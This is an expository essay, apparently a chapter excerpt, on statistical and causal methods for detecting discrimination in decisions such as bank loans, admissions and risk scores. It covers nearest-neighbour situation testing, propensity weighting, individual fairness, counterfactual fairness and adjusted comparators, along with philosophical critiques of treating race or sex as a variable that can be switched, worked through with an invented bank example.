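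Pappadà and Pauli also tried shuffling the race labels at random, but this is less useful for estimating the number of false alarms. Shuffling breaks the link between race and the other features, so it removes the mismatched neighbours along with any discrimination, and the tester's estimate would be too low.

### Other ways to choose and weight neighbours

Pappadà and Pauli's own method sorts numbers such as age into bands and compares a person only with people who fall in the same band or category on every feature, so it doesn't use distances. These groups soon become empty as features are added. The method therefore adds the features one at a time, keeps the last comparison available for each person, and averages the results over many random orders of the features.

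When they added artificial discrimination to the records, their scores responded more clearly than those of a nearest-neighbour test with 32 neighbours. The method still depends on where the bands begin and end. If one band covers incomes from 40,000 to 50,000, the method treats people who earn 41,000 and 49,000 as having the same income, and a cut-off between those incomes produces the same kind of false alarm.

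Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, keep the neighbours but correct for the remaining differences between them. They estimate the propensity score *e(x)*, which is the chance that a person with features *x* belongs to the protected group. In a test for discrimination against women, each man then counts with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)}$$

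so that men whose features are common among women count for more.

The invented bank shows the effect if the tester treats its whole pool as one neighbourhood. Of the 180 applicants with under five years in their jobs, 120 are women, so *e* is 2/3 and each man in that group has a weight of 2. Of the 220 with longer tenure, 80 are women, which gives each man a weight of 4/7. The bank refused 45 of the 60 men with short tenure and 35 of the 140 with long tenure, or 40% of all the men. With the weights, the men's refusal rate becomes

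$$\frac{45 \times 2 + 35 \times 4/7}{60 \times 2 + 140 \times 4/7} = \frac{110}{200} = 55\%$$

That equals the women's rate, so the 15-point gap disappears. The strength of this result depends on how well we can justify letting tenure explain a refusal. Qureshi and colleagues leave the final choice of features to an expert and remove any that are near-perfect stand-ins for the protected characteristic. They also warn against including too many features. If someone's features make it certain that she is a woman, *e* is 1, the weight is infinite, and the file contains no comparable man. Even with a good set of features, omitted-variable bias remains possible.

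Another approach changes the weights in the distance function. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) used a causal model of the data to decide who is similar. Their distance includes only the features that directly affect the decision and gives more weight to those with a larger effect. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) criticizes the formula as needlessly complex because a tester has to recompute the causal effects for every pair of people, and notes that other matching methods use much simpler distances.

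In a simplified version for the invented bank, a difference of a thousand in income would count for one point and a year in the job for two, as in the bank's own formula. Carl would be eight points from Anna, and Dan would be six. This measure suits a test for direct discrimination, which checks whether the bank applied its standard evenly. It is a bad choice for indirect discrimination, because similarity then depends on the bank's own rule. If the bank doubled the weight on years in the job, Carl would be sixteen points from Anna and look like a worse comparator, just as the rule became harder on women.

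Testers can also estimate the weights or reduce the features to a single score. *From Laws to Algorithms* describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weighted distance from the data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) counts the need for a distance function as a drawback of all such methods. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) predict the outcome from a few features they consider fair and match people across groups on that prediction. They took the idea from the Apple Card controversy, in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said his credit limit was ten times his wife's although their finances were similar. A single score makes matches easier to find, but it can pair a man who has large assets and a poor credit record with a woman who has few assets and a good credit record.

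### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the distance function a larger role. They used it to define fairness itself, in a condition now known as individual fairness:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

Here *d(x, y)* is the distance between persons *x* and *y*, and *Mx* is the system's set of probabilities for person *x*, one for each possible outcome. *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For a loan that the bank either approves or refuses, *D* can be the difference between two applicants' probabilities of approval. If *d(x, y)* is 0.1, those probabilities may differ by at most ten percentage points.

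The condition covers every pair of people, including two men. It also rules out most sharp cut-offs. The invented bank refuses everyone with a total of 49 and approves everyone with 50, so their chances of approval differ by 1, the maximum. That meets the condition only if the distance function treats these applicants as completely different.

Suppose a regulator defined the distance between two applicants as the difference in their totals divided by 20. The chance of approval could then rise by no more than five percentage points for each extra point. One rule within this limit would refuse everyone with 40 points or fewer, approve everyone with 60 or more, and raise the chance evenly in between. Anna, with 46 points, would have a 30% chance of a loan, and Carl, with 54, would have a 70% chance. The false alarms in the synthetic study arose because near neighbours could get opposite answers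 with certainty, which this rule would prevent. However, the bank would have to tell some applicants that they had been refused by a random draw.

A bank could also satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance, whatever their finances. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker choose, from all the rules that meet the condition, the one that best serves its goals. They show that a computer can find this rule efficiently.

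The condition does little to protect a group that the distance function places far from everyone else. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people in the majority. The distance function treats everyone with a low score as similar and places them far from everyone with a high score. A hostile lender could then send an offensive advertisement to everyone with a low score, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating similar people alike.

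So the choice of the distance function *d* determines how much protection the condition gives. Dwork and colleagues wanted someone other than the decision-maker to choose it, such as a regulator, or a civil rights organization that proposes a function for others to adopt. They wanted it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar for the purpose of the decision, or otherwise society's best approximation. They admit that one of the hardest parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a function is available.

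### Learning the distance from people's judgments

Dwork and colleagues suggested asking a panel of experts how far apart various pairs of people are, and estimating the other distances from the answers. Several researchers have since developed the idea. Ilvento (2019) proposed relying on a human arbiter, and Wang and colleagues (2019) learned a distance from people's judgments of criminal defendants. Bechavod and colleagues (2020) used judgments about particular pairs instead of a distance function.

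*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method that uses only a sample of the distances between people can guarantee fair treatment for every pair, and it aims for a weaker guarantee that can be proved.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) reported a study of defendants scored by COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. For each pair, they saw two cards with the defendants' age, sex, charge and criminal history, and answered the question "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The instructions defined defendants as similarly situated if giving them significantly different risk scores would be unfair. The cards did not show race, but the task heading named the population the defendants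 came from, so the annotators were not blind to race.

The annotators agreed moderately well. Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. Shah then took the majority's answer for each pair, counted ties as "not similar", and fitted a separate distance function for each population:

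$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top} M (x - x')}$$

The matrix *M* contains a weight for every feature and every combination of two features. At a distance of 1, a pair has a 50% chance of counting as similar under the fitted model.

A second study measured how large a difference in risk scores people would accept between similar defendants. Thirty Black respondents judged pairs of Black defendants and thirty white respondents judged pairs of white defendants, 200 pairs each. The Black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and the white respondents 50%. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a difference of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, while for the typical white respondent that difference was 0.063.

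These figures do not establish that the two groups have different standards. On another measure of tolerance, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups included zero. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the groups judged different defendants.

The study's main limitation for discrimination testing is that no annotator compared a Black defendant with a white one. The study produced one distance among Black defendants and another among white defendants, but finding a white comparator for a Black defendant requires a distance between the two populations. Shah acknowledges that rules within each population would let a system score every member of one population 0 and every member of the other 1. Dwork and colleagues had expected comparisons between groups to be the difficult part. They thought machine learning could supply much of the distance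 within a group, but that comparing people across groups might need human insight.

Shah also tested how easily a scoring system could comply with the tolerances. Training a model to respect them reduced the share of similar pairs whose scores differed too much from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. But moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5 removed all the observed violations without changing who was above or below 0.5. A court that used 0.5 as its threshold would treat every defendant as before. A tester should therefore apply the distance function to the decisions people receive as well as to their scores.

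The models in that comparison used partly different features from those the annotators saw, so the results do not show how well the models matched the annotators' idea of similarity.

### Does the distance hide the moral question?

Westen's objection that likeness presupposes a standard also applies to individual fairness. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that policymakers would have to define the distance between people, that this is not simple, and that people who are similar for one decision may not be similar for another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also asks where the distance is supposed to come from, though it considers imposing one from outside a sound goal.

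*Fair Enough?* (2023) adds that if a decision-maker may use every variable that correlates with the outcome, hardly any indirect discrimination remains. A distance built from all the predictors of repayment would therefore bring back included-variable bias.

Dwork and colleagues can reply that organizations already use such distances without publishing them. A lender that relies on credit scores has decided which borrowers are alike, as has a college that adds up grades and test results. Writing the distance down at least lets others dispute it. If the bank published its distance, Anna could see that a year in the job counts as much as 2,000 of income, and could demand the repayment records that justify it.

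This reply is good for a simple formula but much weaker for a learned one. Shah's function uses seven features, so each matrix contains 28 weights, and few defendants could tell from them what the annotators had thought. One of the features is sex. In a test for sex discrimination, including sex in the distance would make the difference between a man and a woman a reason to treat them differently, which is the point in dispute.

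Dwork and colleagues also allow a regulator to change the distance for moral reasons. If unequal access to resources has held back a group's members, the regulator can treat the group's strongest candidates as similar to the strongest candidates in other groups, even when their recorded results are lower. This answers the objection that a distance must preserve existing disadvantages. But the choice between the original distance and the changed one still has to be justified on grounds outside the mathematics, which works equally well with both.

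Asking a panel makes the choice less dependent on one tester's opinion, and a split vote is evidence that a comparison is contested. The panel's answer still depends on who sits on it and what they see. If most members say that Anna is similar to Ben and not to Carl, they may believe that tenure predicts repayment, or they may never have considered why women's tenure is shorter. The tester should therefore publish the question, the information on the cards, the make-up of the panel and the share of votes on each pair. The tester should also include pairs in which one person belongs to the protected group and the other does not.

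## Whether other characteristics can stay the same when race or sex changes

Swapping the name on a résumé and searching the records for a man with Anna's income both assume that a person's other characteristics can stay the same while their race or sex changes. An American federal appeals court made the same assumption in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1996), when it asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been the same. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, cites that decision to support his own account of discrimination. Some critics think the court's question makes no sense.

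### The argument that no one is identical but for race

In a 1984 television sketch, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and walks around New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him 50,000 dollars without collateral or identification. It looks like a perfect all-else-equal test. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, agrees that experiments of this kind can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they isolate the effect of race. Her argument has four steps:

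1. To measure the effect of race alone, a tester must change a person's race and nothing else that matters to the decision.
2. Race is a social category, which slavery, segregation and immigration law built up over centuries. Skin colour and names only signal it.
3. The category shapes what people have, such as their schooling, and how others interpret what they have.
4. Changing a person's race therefore changes the rest of the person too, and leaves no separate effect of race to measure.

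Most academics and judges say they accept the second step, so the dispute is mainly about the last two. A white Eddie Murphy would have had a different childhood, and probably different schools and neighbours. Kohler-Hausmann compares imagining him to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in 2017. That question involves much more than the inauguration, because much of the previous year would also have had to go differently.

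Employers may interpret the same credential differently depending on an applicant's race, even when the applicant is fictitious. Suppose a tester gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. An employer may value the Black applicant's diploma less because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. If the tester names a mostly white school on both résumés, the Black applicant becomes unusual, and the employer may draw conclusions from that. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no choice of school is neutral, and that to defend a choice, a tester must know how race affects schooling and have a view about what is fair.

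She also argues that a causal effect would not be enough to establish discrimination. An officer who arrests people because he hates freckles is behaving badly, but society has no reason to treat freckles as it treats race. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a chance above 36% if Harvard treated him as white and above 95% if it treated him as African American. People can accept those figures and still disagree about whether Harvard wronged him.

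Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can keep using audits and statistical comparisons if they stop calling the results the effect of race. In her view, résumé studies are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment. Westen similarly argues that a judgment of likeness depends on a prior standard.

### Sex as a variable in a causal model

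Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex and direct it at causal models. They use the Berkeley admissions case, in which women applied more often to competitive departments. In Pearl's simplest model, sex (S) affects the choice of department (D), and both affect admission (R):

$$D = f(S), \qquad R = g(S, D)$$

To find the direct effect of sex, a tester fixes the department, changes S in the second equation and sees whether R changes. This requires modularity, meaning that altering one equation leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works this way. They argue that men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics is part of what sex means in our society and affects how people judge a woman who applies. If that tendency disappeared, an admissions committee might respond differently to an applicant's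 sex, so *g* could change along with *f*.

Their analogy is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. If the diagram were modular, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. That is absurd, because attending Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational, but the rejection has no wider social meaning. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, we would have a reason to object to the rejection as discrimination. So the direct effect is objectionable because of the patterns that a causal model sets aside as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for separating direct from indirect effects. They would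 keep diagrams, but use them to show what makes up a social category.

The argument seems stronger against predictions about a changed society than against a test of one decision. Changing the sex on a single application does not alter what sex means to anyone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that individual cases matter only as evidence of general relationships, but a court deciding one person's complaint has a different purpose. They also leave open how to tell which features belong to a category and which are effects of it. Anna's four years in her job might reflect what society expects of women, or might result from one employer's decision to dismiss her.

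### Perceived race

In 2011, the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin published the best-known defence of causal tests. Rubin had long held that something counts as a cause only if someone could, at least in principle, change it. A tester can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, though not the race itself. Greiner and Rubin therefore treated the decision-maker as the subject of the experiment and perceived race as what the experimenter changes.

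The moment of perception also determines what a tester may control for. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a case in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers. The department's expert analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops, and the judge objected that he had not controlled for factors such as the drivers' behaviour towards officers. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for that behaviour could hide discrimination, as controlling for "furtive movements" could in New York, because the officers may have judged it after noticing the driver's ethnicity. Anything that happened before the officer perceived the driver's ethnicity, including earlier discrimination, counts as background.

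Kohler-Hausmann answers that this only moves the imaginary identical person into the decision-maker's mind. If employers value a diploma differently when they see a Black name, they never consider two identical applicants. She also points out that some decisions have no moment of first perception. Police commanders, for instance, always know the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where they send patrols.

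Her first objection, like Heckman's, does little to weaken a test of only whether the name changes the decision. If an employer rejects an applicant because the name made the diploma seem less valuable, the name has changed the decision. The result does not show that the employer dislikes Black people as such, but the rejected applicant has a complaint in either case.

Álvarez and Ruggieri also think the all-else-equal comparator can be useful for finding direct discrimination. They consider it well suited to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, because the committee cares only about the playing, which should not depend on sex.

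People could read too much into a narrow result. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, observe that social scientists and some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment as an outcome caused by race. They explain that the usual approach treats the effect of perceived race as the effect of race, so such a study could discredit a complaint in court. Anna's bank, for example, would pass despite its tenure rule.

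### Race as a bundle of sticks

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed another defence in 2016. They described race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change one element, for example by rewriting an application in a different dialect. They also noted that a researcher controls only the signal an employer receives, and rarely knows what the employer perceives.

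Kohler-Hausmann objects that the elements get their meaning from belonging together. A dialect, for example, may count against an applicant only because listeners associate it with Black speakers. This is a good reason not to add up the separate effects of a name, a dialect and an address and call the total the effect of race. But it does not invalidate a test of one element. If a hiring tool marks applicants down for a dialect, the employer needs to justify this, even if the same dialect would not count against anyone in another society.

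### Clara, Mike and Vincent

Álvarez and Ruggieri take a position between the two sides. They accept that matching people on characteristics shaped by race or sex can hide the disadvantage, but they want to keep causal tests and criticize Kohler-Hausmann for offering no alternative. They propose the adjusted comparator as an alternative.

In their tenure example, Mike matches Clara's 12 publications, while Vincent, who got tenure, has 18. Let *g* be the adjustment that estimates what Clara's record would have been without the penalty of motherhood. Vincent qualifies as her comparator if

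$$d\big(g(x_{\text{Clara}}, a_{\text{Clara}}),\, x_{\text{Vincent}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

If the distance is the difference in publications and *ε* is zero, motherhood must have reduced Clara's output by exactly six papers, but the example does not include this fact. Suppose the university requires 16 papers. If motherhood reduced her output by three, her adjusted comparator has 15 and is denied tenure, just as Mike was. If it reduced her output by four, he has 16 and gets tenure, so a difference of one paper in the estimate determines whether the test finds evidence of discrimination.

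Álvarez and Ruggieri base the example on research into parenthood in academia, which found that it harms mothers' careers more than fathers'. But an average for mothers may be wrong for Clara, who may have lost more papers than average or none.

It is also unclear whether the tester should compare Clara with a father or a childless man. A male Clara would presumably be a father, and may also have written fewer papers as a result. Comparing her with a childless man would remove the whole effect of having children, while comparing her with a father would remove only the extra effect on women. If childless women with 18 papers also get tenure, the complaint is about how the university treats mothers.

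The adjustment addresses one of Kohler-Hausmann's objections, since the tester no longer assumes that Clara's record would have been the same if she were a man. It does not address her objection to treating sex or race as a separate cause, because the model still contains a variable for sex, which the tester switches from one value to the other. In Álvarez and Ruggieri's law school model, being non-white lowers an applicant's predicted test score by 4.64 points, whether the applicant is Black or Asian, rich or poor. Representing the effect of race with a single number is the kind of simplification that Kohler-Hausmann rejects.

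Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also consider a world in which as many women as men apply to mathematics. They question whether knowing how a university would treat women in that world helps to decide whether it discriminates now. The same doubt applies to imagining Clara's career in a world without unequal childcare.

Path-specific causal methods separate the routes by which race or sex affects a decision, keep the effects along routes the tester considers fair, and remove the rest. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that these methods still treat race as a variable that can be switched on and off at the top of the causal diagram. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) adds that they take that diagram as given.

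So the adjusted comparator mostly moves the problem into the causal model. Álvarez and Ruggieri admit that their model represents only one of several plausible views of how the world should be, and that agreeing on a model is hard. They defend it as a way of stating assumptions openly, which is an advantage. Someone who rejects Vincent as a comparator can argue that six papers is too high an estimate, which evidence can help resolve, or that a university need not compensate for how families divide childcare, which is at least a clear disagreement about fairness.

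### Formal and substantive equality

The choice between Mike and Vincent also depends on the law's purpose. Formal equality means treating like cases alike and taking existing differences between people as given, which favours Mike. Substantive equality also means considering whether people had a fair chance to acquire what the decision rewards, which is a reason to consider Vincent.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that EU law aims at substantive equality and that its ban on indirect discrimination serves that aim. They quote a 1965 speech in which President Lyndon Johnson said that freeing a man hobbled by chains for years and bringing him to the starting line of a race does not make the race fair. They note that substantive equality is controversial in the United States.

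Their account only partly supports the comparison with Vincent. They take substantive equality of opportunity to mean changing procedures and criteria so that applicants compete on equal terms, for example by relying less on recommendation letters. It does not guarantee each person the result they would have had in a fairer world. The comparison may help Clara argue that counting publications puts mothers at a disadvantage, but the university could still try to justify its rule. Even if the university failed, the remedy might be to give parents more time to publish, which would not necessarily give Clara tenure.

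### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

Wachter and colleagues use the same distinction to classify fairness measures in machine learning. They call a measure bias preserving if a system that reproduces its training labels perfectly always passes it, and bias transforming if such a system may fail.

Suppose the invented bank trains a model on its past decisions, and the model copies them perfectly. It approves 45% of the women and 60% of the men.

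| Measure | What must be equal for women and men | Result for the copy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Error rates, measured against past decisions | Pass, with no errors | Preserving |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among people the bank approved before | Pass, 100% for both | Preserving |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates among all applicants | Fail, 45% and 60% | Transforming |
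| Conditional demographic parity | Approval rates among people with similar job tenure | Pass, 25% or 75% for both | Transforming |

Wachter and colleagues classified 11 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving without qualification. Two more are bias preserving whenever a system can predict the labels perfectly without using the protected characteristic. One of those two requires the same decision for people who differ only in that characteristic, which is the all-else-equal comparison. Counterfactual fairness, which compares people with adjusted versions of themselves, is bias transforming.

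England's 2020 exam results show the danger of preserving past patterns. When the pandemic prevented exams, a regulator's algorithm adjusted pupils' predicted grades to match their schools' previous results. Strong pupils at schools with weak records got lower grades than they deserved, and this disproportionately affected ethnic minority pupils. Yet the algorithm performed well when judged only on how closely it reproduced historical patterns.

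Wachter and colleagues consider bias-preserving measures suitable for tasks with a reliable right answer, such as predicting a biopsy result, and for cases where the law has already accepted a disparity as justified. But where unjustified inequality is known to exist, they argue that using such a measure to make decisions can itself create a *prima facie* case of discrimination, which the organization must then justify.

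The last row of the table shows a weakness in the classification, because conditional demographic parity counts as bias transforming, yet the copy passes it and keeps the whole 15-point gap. Wachter and colleagues can reply that the measure makes the tester choose tenure openly and defend the choice, and they say that a bias-transforming measure may still be the wrong one. That is fair, but then the label describes the decision a tester has to make, not what happens to the bias. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee that more women get loans either, since the bank could meet it just by refusing another 30 men.

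If the labels the system learns from recorded who would repay instead of whom the bank had approved, equal opportunity would preserve a pattern much easier to defend. But no bank has such records for the people it refused.

Álvarez and Ruggieri complain that Wachter and colleagues do not explain clearly how to apply their proposals. They also reverse two of the labels, calling demographic parity bias preserving and equal opportunity bias transforming. The name "equal opportunity" may have caused the confusion, since Wachter and colleagues warn that the technical measure differs from the legal ideal.

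### The argument about class

Álvarez and Ruggieri also discuss *The Trouble with Disparity* (2020), by the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels and the political scientist Adolph Reed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Black Americans died at a higher rate than other groups, and some people suspected a genetic cause. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri's summary, researchers found no genetic cause, and race made no difference once they controlled for other factors. Michaels and Reed concluded that the underlying problem was economic inequality, and that Americans find it easier to talk about racial discrimination than about discrimination by income.

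Kohler-Hausmann's argument casts doubt on the claim that a study has "controlled for other factors". If being Black in America partly consists of having a worse chance of good schools, housing and jobs, then a researcher who controls for those things removes part of what race is, and finding no remaining gap would not show that race is irrelevant.

Michaels and Reed's concern still applies to adjusted comparators. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant both have low incomes because they grew up poor. A model that removes the effect of race will raise the Black applicant's income in the comparison and leave the white applicant's unchanged. Most poor Americans are not Black, so many people with the same disadvantage would get no adjustment. A model of the penalty for mothers would likewise make no adjustment for a father who published only 12 papers because he was raising his children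 alone. Discrimination law generally makes the same distinction, protecting people against unfair treatment based on race or sex but seldom against unfair treatment based on poverty.

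## Building an adjusted comparator from a causal model

To compare Anna with the man she would have been, a tester has to quantify how being a woman has disadvantaged her. A causal model provides those numbers and uses them to build a complete profile of that man. The tester can then run the profile through the bank's formula or look for real men who resemble it.

### From Anna to David in three steps

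A structural causal model consists of the recorded features, an equation for each one, and unrecorded background factors that account for whatever the equations leave out. Suppose the men who apply to the invented bank earn 40,000 on average and have spent seven years in their jobs, while the women earn 36,000 and have spent five. A tester who attributes both differences to sex can write, with *S* = 1 for a woman, *S* = 0 for a man and income in thousands,

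$$\text{income} = 40 - 4S + U_1, \qquad \text{years} = 7 - 2S + U_2$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the person's remainders, the amounts by which he or she differs from the average for that sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use Judea Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual person:

1. Infer the remainders (abduction). Anna earns 38, which is 2 more than the average woman, and has four years in her job, which is one fewer. So $U_1$ is 2 and $U_2$ is −1.
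2. Change the protected characteristic (action). The tester sets *S* to 0 and keeps Anna's remainders.
3. Recompute the features (prediction). Income becomes 40 + 2 = 42, and years become 7 − 1 = 6.

The result is an imaginary man, David. His total is 42 + 2 × 6 = 54, so the bank would approve his loan, and *δ* is 1.

Ben has the same income and tenure as Anna, but under this model they are not similarly situated. He earns 2,000 less than the average man and has three years less tenure than him, while Anna earns more than the average woman. Kusner and colleagues make the general point that if sex affects the features, a man and a woman with identical features must differ in their background factors.

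### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues based a definition of fairness on this comparison. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly:

$$P(Y_{a'}{=}1 \mid x_i, a_i) = P(Y_{a_i}{=}1 \mid x_i, a_i)$$

The left side is the chance that person *i* would have been approved as a member of another group, *a′*, and the right side is the chance of approval in the person's actual group, $a_i$. Both sides start from the same observed person, so they use the same inferences about the background factors. The invented bank fails because it refuses Anna and would approve David.

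The bank fails although its formula ignores sex, and in some cases ignoring the protected characteristic is itself the problem. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version, the preference for red is *X* = *αA* + *βU* and the accident rate is *γU*, where *U* is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from *X* alone overcharges that race. One that uses both *X* and *A* can subtract the part of the preference due to race:

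$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}(X - \alpha A) = \gamma U$$

This prediction is counterfactually fair, but an insurer that uses customers' race in its pricing formula risks a claim of direct discrimination, even if it does so to cancel an unfair effect.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected characteristic does not affect. The invented bank could score applicants on their remainders, $U_1$ plus twice $U_2$, which gives Anna and David 0 each. In effect, it would compare each applicant with the average for their own sex. If the remainders follow the same distribution in both groups, the bank would approve women and men at the same rate. Under this model, the whole 15-point gap in approvals therefore counts as unfair, because the tester attributed all the average differences in income and tenure to sex when writing the equations.

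Kusner and colleagues tested scoring on remainders by predicting first-year grades in the law school data. The typical error was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a prediction that used every feature, including race and sex.

### Searching near David instead of Anna

A tester who can run the bank's formula only has to enter David's figures, but one who has only past decisions needs to find real men who resemble David. In 2023, Alvarez and Ruggieri proposed counterfactual situation testing, which finds the *k* women nearest to Anna and the *k* men nearest to David. Ordinary situation testing chooses both groups by their closeness to Anna, but is otherwise the same.

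Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the aim as "fairness given the difference", a phrase they took from a panel discussion that included Kohler-Hausmann. They use it to defend the kind of causal model that she rejects.

The table shows how many people each method flagged in the law school records and in the synthetic loan data.

| Data and characteristic | *k* | Flagged with all-else-equal comparator | Flagged with adjusted comparator |
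|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 25 | 40 | 296 |
| Law school, race | 100 | 64 | 400 |
| Law school, sex | 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Law school, sex | 100 | 258 | 296 |
| Synthetic loans, sex | 15 | 55 | 288 |
| Synthetic loans, sex | 100 | 107 | 395 |

For race, the adjusted comparator produced six to seven times as many cases as the ordinary method. For sex in the law school data, the difference was small, and the ordinary method produced more cases with 25 neighbours. When Alvarez and Ruggieri counted only the cases whose lower bound was above zero, the ordinary method also produced more sex cases at two of the five neighbourhood sizes they tried (57 against 43 with 15 neighbours, and 366 against 341 with 250).

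The causal model probably explains the small difference. Alvarez and Ruggieri took its structure from Kusner and colleagues, who had found only a very weak link between sex and either grades or test scores. In their estimates, the weight on grades was 1.06 for women and 0.93 for men, and the weights on test scores were equal. With weights like these, changing a woman's sex to male in the model would slightly lower her grades. That may be why the adjusted comparator yielded fewer cases with 25 neighbours.

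In the synthetic loan data, the adjusted comparator flagged all 55 women whom the ordinary method flagged, and 233 more. The averages for those 233 show why the ordinary method missed them. The bank's software approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000.

| | Women near the complainant | Men near the complainant | Men near her counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 86,332 | 85,911 | 96,898 |
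| Balance | 24,734 | 24,790 | 28,677 |
| Salary plus five times balance | 210,002 | 209,861 | 240,283 |
| Share refused | 92% | 99% | 5% |

The men near the complainant were as poor as the women, and the bank refused nearly all of them. The men near her counterfactual were about 30,000 points better off and nearly all got loans.

The example Alvarez and Ruggieri use to introduce the method shows how the adjustment works, but it would not produce a case of discrimination. A woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048 is refused a loan, and the model turns her into a man with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. About 4,700 of the increase in the balance comes from the higher salary, because the model assumes that people's balances rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar they earn. But her total is 70,240 and his is 120,056, both far below the cut-off, so the bank would refuse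 him too, along with almost any man who resembled him.

### Fair to the individual but still flagged

A decision can be counterfactually fair to a woman even when the test flags it. Suppose a woman's total at the invented bank is 41. The model adds 4 to her income and two years to her tenure, which gives her counterfactual a total of 49. The bank would refuse her at either total, so the decision is counterfactually fair. But suppose the bank approved four of the ten men nearest her counterfactual, whose totals are between 47 and 51, and refused all ten women with totals near 41. The test would then flag the decision because the two groups' approval rates differ by 40 percentage points.

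Alvarez and Ruggieri see this as an advantage, because one pair of decisions may not represent how the bank treats similar people. In their experiment, though, the extra cases must have been women the bank approved. With 15 neighbours, and with the complainant and her counterfactual counted as members of their groups, the test flagged 420 women. The bank had refused 376 of them and would have approved their counterfactuals. The other 44 passed the test of counterfactual fairness, so each got the same decision as her counterfactual. The bank refused nobody in their comparison groups of men, which included the counterfactuals.

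The test flagged these women, whom the bank had not refused, because the bank had refused women with slightly lower totals. In one case, the bank had refused 12 of the 16 women in the group. An investigator might use that as a sign of where the bank's cut-off hurts women most, but it is not evidence that the bank wronged the flagged women.

### Why more cases do not mean better detection

Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that their method detects the bank's reliance on biased information better than ordinary situation testing does. This is reasonable for the synthetic loans, because they built a penalty for women into the data and gave the test a model with the same structure. Someone testing a real bank would not know the true equations. In the law school study, nobody knows what grades the non-white applicants would have had if they had been white, so we can't tell how many of the 400 cases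 are correct.

The number of cases the test finds depends on the effects the tester assumes. If the tester doubled the assumed penalty for being a woman, the counterfactual men would have higher incomes and the test would flag more women, even though the bank's decisions had not changed. If the tester set the penalty to zero, David would have the same income and tenure as Anna, and the method would be the same as ordinary situation testing.

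A statistically significant result does not show that the assumed penalty is right. In the synthetic data, the confidence interval had a lower bound above zero in 272 of the 288 cases. The interval allows for chance in the decisions about the neighbours, but its calculation treats the counterfactual profile as known, so an error in the assumed penalty would not make it wider.

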